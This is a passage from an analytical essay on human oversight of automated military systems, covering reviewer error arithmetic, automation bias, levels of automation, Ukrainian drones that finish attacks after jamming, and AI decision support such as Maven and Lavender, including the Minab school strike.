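If the machine is wrong on 5% of tracks (e), and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors (c) but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers (o), the final error rate is 2% + 1.9% = 3.9%, slightly lower than the machine's 5% alone. If the reviewer catches only 30% of errors, the rate rises to 3.5% + 1.9% = 5.4%, which is worse than the machine alone. The table gives the same results for 1,000 tracks, and adds pairs of reviewers who judge independently and can each overrule the machine.

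| Who reviews | Machine errors caught | Correct labels overruled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| One reviewer who catches 30% | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 60% | 42 | 38 | 46 |
| Two reviewers who each catch 30% | 26 | 38 | 62 |

A second reviewer makes the result worse in both cases, because correct labels far outnumber errors and so there are many more chances to overrule a correct label by mistake. In practice, two reviewers are also rarely independent. Three other people on the *Vincennes* supported the report of a descent, and Crowe doubted that they had all reached that conclusion separately.

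At these rates, a single reviewer has to catch at least 38% of the machine's errors to remove more than they add. This threshold rises as the machine improves. If the machine is wrong less than about 2% of the time, a reviewer who overrules 2% of its correct labels will add more errors than they remove, even if they catch every one. People also seem to catch fewer errors when a machine is consistently accurate. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with such a machine than with one whose accuracy varied.

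This calculation counts all errors equally, but shooting down the air ambulance is worse than holding fire on one drone that might miss. In the battery's quiet month, it raised 19 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so if it fired at everything it flagged, it would fire at about 100 harmless objects. An operator with a 60% catch rate would stop about 60 of those shots and wrongly block only 0.4 shots at real drones. Even an operator who caught 30% would be well worth having.

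In the raid, the software raises 19 correct alarms and an average of 0.2 false ones. The same operator stops an average of 0.12 wrong shots and 0.38 right ones, and delays the rest. Requiring approval therefore makes sense on quiet nights but makes very little sense during a raid with the air route closed. Approval doesn't help in either case with the one hostile drone in twenty that the software never flags.

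A single catch rate also doesn't show which errors people catch. An operator will easily spot that the software has called a cow a drone. But the classifier sometimes mistakes a helicopter approaching head-on for a drone, and the operator may do the same, especially with only the same blurred camera picture to go on. Reviewers may therefore be worst at catching the errors that matter most. A call from air traffic control would help more than a second look at the picture, because it gives the operator information that the classifier didn't have.

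### What training and displays can change

Forces should measure these rates before they rely on them. The Boeing 737 Max shows the danger of relying on assumptions instead. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, did not explain it well to pilots, and assumed that they would respond in certain ways if it went wrong. Kahn and colleagues describe how pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed in a near miss and in two crashes that killed 346 people.

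For the battery, testers could run operators through 1,000 simulated tracks with 50 planted errors. If the operators caught 30 of the 50, testers could be fairly confident that the real catch rate was between about 45% and 74%, above the 38% threshold. They could use the 950 correctly labeled tracks to measure how often operators wrongly overruled the software. This works if the real machine errs 5% of the time. If it errs once in 1,000 tracks, planting 50 errors at a realistic rate would take 50,000 tracks, so testers would have to plant them more often. Operators who meet many errors stay more alert, so the test would probably overstate their catch rate.

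Training might raise the catch rate if it includes cases in which the machine is wrong. After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added checks before an engagement, taught crews how to question a classification, and included incidents like those of 2003 in the training. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer than before and that operators still moved on before they became really proficient. Similar incidents still happened in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

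A little training may even do harm. Kahn and Horowitz found in their earlier study of the public that people who know a little about AI can be more likely than others to rely on it too much, just as beginners in many fields are overconfident. If this applies to soldiers, a short introduction to the battery could leave a crew more trusting and no better at spotting its mistakes. Supervised practice on difficult cases seems a better use of the time, though nobody has yet shown how much it helps crews catch mistakes.

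Even good training can't keep people alert indefinitely. The general in charge of the Army's air defence school told Hawley's laboratory that a Patriot crew's work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people who only watch a machine work to stay vigilant. Shorter shifts or giving the operator a real part in identifying tracks on quiet nights might help.

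Displays can make a mistake easier or harder to see. The large screens in front of the *Vincennes*'s captain could not show an aircraft's altitude as it changed, so he would have had to look at a smaller console for it. Crowe suggested showing simply whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separating the most important data from the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, announced changes to the displays, along with psychological testing for Aegis operators.

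More warnings don't always help. When Air France Flight 447's autopilot shut off over the Atlantic in 2009, the cockpit produced so many alerts that the pilots apparently didn't recognise that the aircraft was stalling, even though one of the alerts was a stall warning. For the battery, a short display of speed, height, heading and transponder signal would probably be more useful than a row of flashing lights or a long explanation from the software. Research cited in the cadet study suggests that both oversimplified and demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

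The most promising design makes the operator check the evidence independently. On a quiet night, the battery could show the track without a label and reveal the classifier's conclusion only after the operator had identified it. If the two disagreed, the battery would hold fire while the operator called air traffic control. This order, roughly that of the cadet experiment, prevents the software's label from influencing the operator's first judgment. The check takes perhaps twenty seconds, which the crew can spare for one slow track but not for ten drones at once.

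Crews also need a rule for late information. Crowe recommended that the *Vincennes*'s air-warfare officers confirm or correct important reports, especially those that change the situation just as the captain is about to fire. Under such a rule, an operator at the battery who hears "it's diving at us" would have to read the height from the screen before approving the shot. This check takes a second or two, and on the *Vincennes* it would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

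## Which decisions should go to the operator nearest the action?

Requiring an operator's approval makes sense on a quiet night, but mostly slows the battery down during a raid with the air route closed. The air force therefore has to assign each decision separately, based on whether the software, the operator at the console, or a commander further away is likely to make it best in the time available.

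### Dividing work between people and machines

An early guide for engineers on dividing work between people and machines came from a 1951 report on the future of air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It included 11 statements about what each does better. Fitts and his co-authors thought people were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts, reasoning from examples and using judgment. They thought machines were better at reacting quickly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly, calculating, and doing many things at once. Taken literally, the list gives each task to whichever does it better. At the battery, the software would follow ten tracks at once, and the operator would notice that a track labelled as a drone is following the river, as the air ambulance usually does.

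Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do, and image classifiers now recognise many patterns very well. A more lasting problem is that automating one task changes the others. Once software does the tracking, the operator watches a screen instead of the sky and may not notice the river. The list also doesn't help with tasks that people and machines both do badly, such as telling an attacker from a lost hobbyist.

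*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, replaced the either-or choice with a scale of ten levels. The levels are roughly as follows, in the wording that later became standard.

| Level | What the software does | At the battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The crew searches the sky with binoculars |
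| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every track and every weapon |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | It shows the three most urgent tracks |
| 4 | Recommends one | It recommends a shot at track 7 |
| 5 | Acts if the operator approves | It fires when the operator presses a button |
| 6 | Acts unless the operator objects in time | It fires after five seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | It fires and then tells the operator |
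| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The operator has to look up what it shot at |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own rules require it | It reports only misses |
| 10 | Acts without involving anyone | It fires with nobody at the console |

A battery with a human in the loop is at level 5 or below. "On the loop" is vaguer because it can mean level 6, where the operator can stop a shot, or level 7, where the operator may only be able to stop the next one. An air force that uses the phrase in its rules should specify which level it means.

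A single number also doesn't show which part of the job the software does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore sets a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. With the air route open, the battery could find, follow and label tracks and aim automatically, but stay at level 5 for the decision to fire. In a raid, the crew would change only the level for that decision. The paper recommends that designers first consider how each choice affects people's workload, awareness and skill, and then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

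The model may still describe real operators poorly. Human factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a colleague's criticism that models like this one, which treat people as information processors, may not match how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face. A setting for the battery that looks sensible on paper therefore still needs a trial with a real crew.

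### Thirteen things to consider

In *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) collected people's worries instead of comparing abilities. They wrote the study for CNA, the US Navy's federally funded research centre, to produce a list that engineers could turn into contract requirements and commanders could use as a checklist. They went through almost 200 documents, some by campaigners against autonomous weapons, and extracted 4,641 possible risks. After removing duplicates and anything that nobody could measure or test, they had 565 questions (a form at the front of the study gives 559). They sorted these into 13 dimensions, which the battery example can illustrate.

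| Dimension | A question for the battery |
|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | Do the supplier, the testers and the crew mean the same thing by "hostile"? |
| Continuity of legal accountability | Who answers for a shot during a change of shift? |
| Degree of autonomy | Can the crew reduce the automation when the route opens? |
| Necessity of autonomy | Would a simpler weapon protect the base as well? |
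| Command and control | What does the battery do if the console loses its link? |
| Presence of protected persons and objects | Could an air ambulance be in the area? |
| Pre-operational audit logs | Where did the training pictures come from, and who changed them? |
| Operational audit logs | Can investigators see what the screen showed? |
| Human-machine teaming | Does a person exercise judgment over the use of force? |
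| Test and evaluation adequacy | Did the testers fly helicopters at 200 metres? |
| Autonomy training and education | Does the crew know which helicopters confuse the classifier? |
| Mission duration and geographic extent | Could the weather change before automatic fire expires? |
| Civil and natural rights | Who may keep the camera's footage of private pilots? |

Stumborg and her or his co-authors could have ranked the questions but chose not to, because their importance depends on the mission.

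They point out that only two of their documents mentioned recognising an act of surrender, which matters in many fights, so counting mentions wouldn't have produced a useful ranking either. They also call the questions considerations, not requirements. A commander who answers "no" to one must either reduce the risk or accept it. This is reasonable, since no force can remove every risk, but a commander could answer "no" to forty questions, accept all the risks, and still have followed the method.

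All four methods help divide work between people and software, but they are much less helpful in settling whether the operator or someone higher up should decide.

### The operator or headquarters

People close to the action know things that never reach headquarters. The battery's crew can hear a helicopter's engine, and may recognise the drone that a local farmer flies over the same field every evening. The crew can also lose contact with headquarters. In 2003 some Patriot batteries had only a weak link to their own battalion, and an enemy planning a raid has good reason to jam the base's communications first. If the crew needs permission from headquarters to fire, the enemy can keep it from firing by cutting off communications.

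Armies also have a long tradition of delegating decisions, which the US Army calls mission command. A commander explains the purpose of an operation and the result it should achieve, known as the commander's intent, and subordinates choose how to achieve it as the situation changes. At the battery, the intent might be to keep drones away from the parked aircraft without endangering civil traffic. An operator who understands this can deal sensibly with a hot-air balloon, even if no rule covers balloons. But mission command depends on trained subordinates who know the intent and have some idea of what neighbouring units are doing, so it doesn't support leaving a decision to an operator who sees only the word "drone".

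The crew also sees only part of the situation. Headquarters may know that a friendly unit is testing its own drones nearby, or that shooting at an aircraft near the border could widen the war. Operators get tired, and the most junior people often work the night shift. Thom Hawkins, a US Army project officer for AI, suggests in an essay for the Modern War Institute that an inexperienced leader may defer to software more than an experienced one would. He adds that forces rarely pair a system with someone with enough expertise to audit its output.

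Ramos (2026) describes making such a decision in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009, his platoon of US Army Rangers was 20 hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

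Ramos still thinks people should make the lethal decisions in close ground combat, because software can't judge whether a child crouching by a road is playing, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in less cluttered places, such as the open ocean or structured airspace, and that software that flagged contradictions might have helped him that day. His experience seems a better argument for giving the operator nearest the action more information than for leaving that operator to decide unaided. All his sources agreed, so a second opinion based on the same reports would probably have agreed too. He presumably needed to know where the other Rangers were.

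### The battery's time budget

Time rules out some of these choices. Identification takes 30 of the 100 seconds before the drone arrives, and if the interceptor needs another 20 to reach it, 50 remain for a decision. One person judging ten drones in turn then has 5 seconds for each, instead of the 7 they would have if we ignored the interceptor's flight time. Even 5 seconds assumes that the software identifies all ten at once and that the battery can have several interceptors in the air.

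The budget depends heavily on how far away the radar first detects the drones.

| Detection distance | Time until arrival | Left for decisions | Per drone, for ten drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 100 seconds | 50 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 4 km | 80 seconds | 30 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 3 km | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 second |
| 2.5 km | 50 seconds | None | None |

Even these figures are generous, because they assume the interceptor meets the drone at the edge of the base. If the crew wants to destroy it 500 metres out, every time budget shrinks by 10 seconds. Each extra kilometre of detection range adds 20 seconds, so an air force that wants people to make more of the decisions might do better to buy a second radar and put it on a hill than to write a stricter approval rule.

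An operator with 50 seconds to deal with one drone has time for a 20-second call to air traffic control, but not for a one-minute call to headquarters. Headquarters may also have outdated information. A drone covers 500 metres in ten seconds, and Americans for Responsible Innovation cites combat research in which delays of about that length in position updates made identification significantly worse.

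The group proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a decision, but making ten such decisions in a row without a pause is harder than making one about a single track that an operator has been watching. According to the group, the Patriot operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds between detection and impact.

### When to refer a decision

A decision is worth referring when referral is expected to prevent more harm than the delay would cause. For the battery, suppose q is the chance that a track is really a crewed aircraft, k is the chance that the person called would know this, H is the harm of shooting it down, and C is the expected harm from waiting. The operator should call if q × k × H is greater than C.

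Suppose the base commander counts shooting down an air ambulance as 100 units of harm and letting a drone through as 5, since many drones miss or hit nothing important. Air traffic control knows of nine in ten crewed aircraft. On a quiet night with the route open, 2% of the tracks that the operator wants to shoot at are crewed. Calling air traffic control before firing therefore avoids 0.02 × 0.9 × 100 = 1.8 units of harm on average. If the 20-second delay makes a drone 4 percentage points more likely to get through, it adds at most 0.2 units of harm. The operator should call unless the chance that the aircraft is crewed is below about one in 450.

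In a raid, the operator could use the same 20 seconds to judge four other drones. If those four get through, the delay results in a loss of 20 units, so a call makes sense only if the chance of a crewed aircraft is above 22%. With the route closed, that chance might be one in 10,000.

An operator who is suspicious of one track during a raid can also hold fire on just that track and move on, without anyone else's help. Wrongly holding fire does 5 units of harm and wrongly shooting does 100, so holding fire is better once the chance that the track is a crewed aircraft exceeds about 5%.

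Nobody can do this arithmetic in five seconds, so the base commander has to choose the weights beforehand and turn the results into standing orders. Choosing the weights is a judgment about lives as much as about probabilities. The standing orders might divide the battery's decisions like this.

| Decision | Who makes it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The ceiling, the hours and the weights | The base commander, in advance | There is time to consult others |
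| Switching on automatic fire | The duty officer | The officer can confirm that the route is closed |
| Holding fire or switching off automatic fire | Anyone in the crew | Waiting for permission could cost more than a mistaken halt |
| A single shot with the route open | The operator, after calling air traffic control | The controllers know which aircraft are flying |
| Shots in a raid with the route closed | The software, with an operator able to stop it | Crewed aircraft are very unlikely, and delay is costly |
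| Any shot at a suspected crewed military aircraft | Headquarters, with the battery holding fire meanwhile | The consequences reach far beyond the base |

The rule depends on accurate estimates. If q comes from the classifier's confidence score, a classifier error can also lead the operator not to call, so the standing orders should rely on facts such as whether the route is open. Calling is also pointless if the person who answers knows nothing that the operator doesn't. Even a better-informed person may take too long to reach, like the Air Force controllers whose approval Patriot crews needed after the F-18 shootdown.

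### Why calling someone late often fails

Someone who joins halfway through an attack has to work out what is happening before making a decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes three levels of awareness that build on one another: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The operator has had time since the first detection to build this awareness. A duty officer who answers the phone 60 seconds into a raid starts with none of it, and only 20 seconds remain to fire.

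The operator also has to stop working to explain the situation to the duty officer. If that takes 15 seconds, the drones, flying at 50 metres a second, come 750 metres closer while nobody is judging the other tracks. The explanation may repeat the operator's mistake. If an operator who has mistaken a helicopter for a drone says "We have a drone at two kilometres, permission to fire?", the duty officer has no reason to suspect a helicopter. Reporting an "unknown object, 200 metres high, 50 metres a second, no transponder signal" would at least leave the question open.

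The crew can avoid some of this by bringing the duty officer in early. An alert could open a line to the duty office and show the same display there as soon as the radar detects anything, before anyone knows whether the officer will have to decide. The officer would lose some sleep on quiet nights. About 120 alarms a month would mean about four of these alerts a day, so the air force might limit them to alarms that occur while the route is open.

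The standing orders also need to cover unanswered calls. An operator who has waited 20 seconds for a reply must know whether to fire or hold, because the crew won't have time to discuss it during the raid.

### Drones that finish an attack without a link

A person at the battery can nearly always reach the weapon, but a Ukrainian drone pilot may be 20 km from the drone. Russian jamming can cut the link between them in the last seconds of an attack. Neither the pilot nor headquarters can then decide anything, and the attack fails unless the drone completes it on its own.

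The military advantage of letting it continue is large. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, a unit needs an average of fewer than one and a half drones per hit, down from five to ten. The figures are rough because the study relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems, and because Ukrainian forces expected drones to land within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point.

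The technology has spread since then. Trench Art, a site that covers the war, reports that AI guidance reached short-range attack drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. In August 2026, an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment told 24 Канал that drones were increasingly able to complete a mission after jamming had cut the link (*Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок*, 2026). A pilot quoted in The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones* said he could not have hit what looked like a Russian tank about 20 km away without AI help. But another pilot told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "raw, unfinished tech" that coped badly with moving vehicles.

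In the simplest case, the pilot picks a tank on the screen, the software locks onto it, and the drone keeps going after the link fails. The pilot has still chosen the target, much as with a homing missile, but can no longer call off the attack. *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that AI guides the drone for the final several hundred metres. At 25 metres a second, 500 metres takes 20 seconds. CSIS reports that some software can lock on from 2 km in good conditions, a distance that would take 80 seconds to cover. In that time an ambulance could stop beside the tank, or the tank's crew could climb out and surrender. A longer lock-on range protects the attack from jamming, but the pilot has to foresee more of what could happen before impact.

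It is much harder to say the pilot made the decision if the drone looks for a target after losing contact. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) relays a New Scientist report about a Ukrainian trial roughly two years earlier. According to the developer Oleksandr Kokhanovsky, the drones lost contact after entering a chosen area near Bakhmut, then searched for targets and attacked on their own. Ukrainian forces later found destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers there, but they have not widely adopted the method.

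Ukraine says Russia is now doing something similar. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and hit a wall, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Digi.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina*, citing The New York Times, reports that Ukrainian investigators believe the Russian military programmed in the approximate target and that software took over on arrival, recognising objects such as propane tanks and steering towards them. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage with readable object-recognition code.

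The module and the code are good evidence that the drone could recognise objects. They are weaker evidence of what steered it in its last seconds, and the investigators work for a country at war with Russia. The drone also missed, so the deaths don't show that software selected those three people. There is some doubt about what the target was. If it was the petrol station, a person chose it and the software only chose where to hit it, but if it was a propane tank, the software may have chosen it.

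A force could let a drone continue some attacks after it loses its link to the pilot, but not all. The drone might continue only if the pilot had locked it onto a particular object within the last 20 seconds, and only while the software was still following that object. Otherwise it would fly into open ground chosen before launch. A commander might accept a longer interval over a trench line with no civilians nearby, but even 20 seconds may be too long in a city. The pilot would still decide whether to attack, and the commander would decide beforehand how long that decision remained valid.

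### Software that decides as a chosen person would

Another approach is to give the machine something like the commander's judgment. In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called In the Moment to study whether software can make difficult decisions as a trusted person would. It focuses on triage, the choice of which casualties to treat first, where experienced medics can disagree and there is no established right answer.

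The researchers give medics hard cases and use their choices to describe how each medic decides, for example how much weight they give to a patient's chance of survival. They then adjust software to match how a chosen person decides. In the planned test, other triage professionals will compare decisions without knowing whether a person or a program made them, and say which decision-maker they would trust with the job.

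Such software might apply the base commander's priorities when the battery has lost contact with headquarters. It would not need a briefing and could handle ten tracks at once. But it would decide as the commander would with the information available at the battery. If the classifier has labelled the air ambulance a drone, both the commander and a perfect imitation would probably fire. The test also measures whether experts are willing to delegate, not whether the decisions turn out well. The approach seems most useful for choosing between known priorities, such as whether to protect the fuel store or the hangar first, and least useful when it is hard to identify what is in the sky.

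### Authority without information

A force can delegate a decision to the operator nearest the action without giving that operator the information needed to make it. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "liability sink" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a system's output without having created it and perhaps without understanding it. One of its examples is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose job was to take over if the software failed, but brought no criminal case against Uber, the company testing the car.

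Ryan and colleagues distinguish four kinds of responsibility that people often confuse: causal, role, legal and moral. Suppose an operator sees the word "drone" on the screen and, after five seconds, approves a shot at the air ambulance. The operator helped cause the deaths, and approving shots was part of the operator's role. Legal liability depends on the law and the orders in force. Moral blame depends largely on whether the operator could have known better, which may well have been impossible with that screen and that much time.

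Ramos, by contrast, had several sources, a radio and the authority to wait, and he accepted responsibility for what he chose to do. The battery's operator may have had no real choice. If so, the duty officer who left approval with the operator while the route was open, or the commander who allowed it, is more to blame than the operator. Software can't take the blame. Stumborg and colleagues changed their research question from "ceding decision-making authority" to "transferring decision-making capabilities" because the legal consensus is that a machine can't hold authority or be accountable.

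Ryan and colleagues propose mapping responsibilities before an accident, listing who has each task and what that person needs to do it. For the battery, the map would show that the operator has to rule out civil aircraft and needs a working line to air traffic control to do so. If the line doesn't exist, the air force finds out in time to install it or take the decision away from the operator.

The air force could also test whether the operator's authority is real by putting 20 qualified operators in a simulator with the same screen, the same five seconds and a helicopter labelled as a drone. If 15 of them fire, the base commander should change the display, the time available or the person who decides, because punishing the next operator who fires won't protect the air ambulance.

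## Does fast decision support leave commanders a real decision?

Commanders usually have more time than the battery's operator, but they approve attacks on things they will never see. Suppose the air force, after repeatedly shooting down drones over the base, decides to bomb the places they come from. Its headquarters has to find workshops, launch sites and lorries across several thousand square kilometres, so it buys a decision support system. The battery's crew can at least check a label by looking up at the sky, while the commander at headquarters gets a list produced largely by software.

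### How software turns sensor data into strike requests

The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, the targeting version of the Pentagon's Maven programme. It runs on software from Palantir. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the Army's version, which applies computer vision to data from satellites and other sensors, carries each strike request through to approval, and stores damage assessments afterwards.

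At the invented headquarters, a system like this might work as follows.

| Step | What the software does | Choices built into the step |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | Combines satellite pictures, radar tracks, intercepted calls and old records | Which sources to include, how old they may be, and when two reports concern the same lorry |
| Label | Marks objects that look like launchers or workshops | How confident it must be before marking one |
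| Rank | Sorts 500 candidates by importance | How much value, confidence and urgency each count |
| Display | Shows the top 20 | What evidence appears beside each one, and what happens to the other 480 |
| Match | Proposes an aircraft and a bomb for each target | Which weapons to consider, and how to estimate the damage nearby |
| Send | Passes the request to the approving officer | Who sees it, and in what order |

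People made all the choices in the last column, but they were mostly engineers and staff officers who set up the software months earlier, and the commander may not know what they chose.

A small change in the ranking rule can change which targets the commander sees. Suppose the software multiplies a target's military value by its confidence in the label. A lorry photographed this morning has a value of 10 and is 60% likely to be a launcher, so it scores 6. A ten-year-old record lists a building as a military store, with a value of 7 and 95% confidence, so the building scores 6.65 and ranks above the lorry. If the software also halved its confidence for every five years since anyone checked the record, the building would score about 1.7 and probably not appear in the top 20. The list would look equally orderly under either rule. Probasco omits details of how Maven works because the US military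 still uses it.

### Where the 20-versus-2,000 figure comes from

Supporters of decision support often cite a claim that Maven let a targeting cell of roughly 20 people do work that took more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure comes from Probasco's study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. She and her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. They concluded that the smaller cell had matched the performance of the 2003 cell, which handled urgent targets and which many people consider the most efficient in US military history.

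Probasco gives no footnote for the comparison and doesn't define "performance". The 20 people were in exercises that began with simple simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, while the 2,000 were fighting a war. The smaller number also seems to leave out much of the work behind the software, which at least 21 companies helped to develop. A large saving is still plausible, because Maven replaced a process in which soldiers had to collect data, seek permission and match munitions by hand. But the comparison is about how much work a small cell can do, and it includes no figure for how often either cell chose the wrong target.

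The claim has become stronger since then. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write that 20 people in 2022 "accomplished targeting work that had required 2,000 personnel", but don't mention at that point that the 20 were in exercises. They also report that the corps's first experiment with Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, but that the system had 20,000 active users by 2025 and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026.

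Army leaders hoped Maven would let artillery units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour. These include decisions to dismiss a target, which can be quick when the software has obviously mistaken a tractor for a tank. Still, one person making 1,000 decisions an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each, less than the battery's operator has during a raid.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel used decision support on a large scale in Gaza before the United States did in Iran. Its two best-known systems are Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which concerns people. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. He based it on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

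According to the officers, Lavender gave people in Gaza a score for how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak had marked up to 37,000 of them as suspected militants. The army checked a sample of several hundred, found the labels right about 90% of the time, and approved wide use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly making sure the target was a man. Officers also said that, early in the war, the army allowed strikes that it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

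The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack. It called such systems "merely tools for analysts" and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an army can require its analysts to verify every target while some of them spend 20 seconds doing it. The dispute over what the database contained is harder to settle, because an outsider can't tell whether an entry merely collected facts about a man or in effect labelled him a militant. Gospel's speed is less disputed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that in the 2021 Gaza war the army's new technology produced 100 targets a day, whereas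 intelligence staff had previously produced about 50 a year.

If the officers' figures are right, the software wrongly marked 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list, or 10%. Checking every name for 20 seconds would take about 206 hours. Checking each for ten minutes would take about 6,200 hours, which 100 analysts could finish in eight working days. An army that size could manage this, so the 20-second check was a choice about how to use its staff, and the software didn't require it. But longer checks would have helped only if the analysts had new evidence to consider.

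### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The United States and Israel began their war with Iran, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The Pentagon also used xAI's Grok within Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to a US government court filing (Outlook India, *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*).

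It isn't clear how many of the strikes began as a suggestion from the software. NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* says that Maven drew on more than 150 data feeds to produce over 1,000 "strike options" for the US military on the first day. Commanders may have rejected many of these options and chosen other targets themselves. Knowing the share they rejected would help a lot, but the Pentagon hasn't published it.

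A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers can work in parallel, so each can spend longer than that on a target. If 20 qualified people are on duty at all times and each reviews different targets, they have about 29 minutes for each one. The table gives the time per target at three rates: the first day of the war, the average of about 400 a day for the rest of the first month, and the Army's goal for Maven.

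| Reviewers on duty at once | 400 a day | 1,000 a day | 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 minutes | 86 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 5 | 18 minutes | 7 minutes | 18 seconds |
| 20 | 72 minutes | 29 minutes | 72 seconds |
| 100 | 6 hours | 2.4 hours | 6 minutes |

The time available for each target depends on the scarcest kind of reviewer. If a headquarters has 20 analysts on duty but only two lawyers, and a lawyer must see every target, each lawyer has less than three minutes per target. Giving every target half an hour of legal review would take 21 lawyers on duty at once, or 63 working eight-hour shifts. A single commander who has to approve all 1,000 targets would have 86 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours without sleep.

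Planners can also start early. They probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, and if they spread 1,000 reviews over 60 days, even one reviewer at a time, working in shifts around the clock, would have 86 minutes for each. But a target checked carefully two months ago may have changed since, so someone has to check it again shortly before the strike, and a fast campaign leaves the least time for that last check.

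Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that military operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the software's output, and that mistakes will follow. He gave no figures. We can't tell whether he is right about Iran without knowing how many reviewers there were and when they worked, and only the Pentagon has that information.

### The strike on the school in Minab

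On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Iranian officials say the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers. Stewart and Ali (2026) note in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that the Iranian figure would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

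The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the building was once inside the installation's perimeter and that a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media. Someone relying on a record from before the wall might reasonably have taken the school for part of a military base, but could have found out what it was by looking it up.

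US officials have discussed the cause with reporters. An early military investigation found that American forces were probably responsible, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) describes a "targeting error". Reuters reported that the officials who prepared the target appeared to have used out-of-date intelligence. By September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) was reporting that Pentagon investigators blamed old intelligence, stale satellite imagery and reliance on AI-assisted targeting. O'Connor's summary of the press reports adds that someone had ignored warnings.

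Other explanations and denials complicate this:

- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.
- Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, told Congress in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base.
- President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to convince him the missile was American.
- Early reports suggested that a chatbot such as Claude had helped choose the target, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* found that it apparently played no decisive role. Anthropic's chief executive said in June that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

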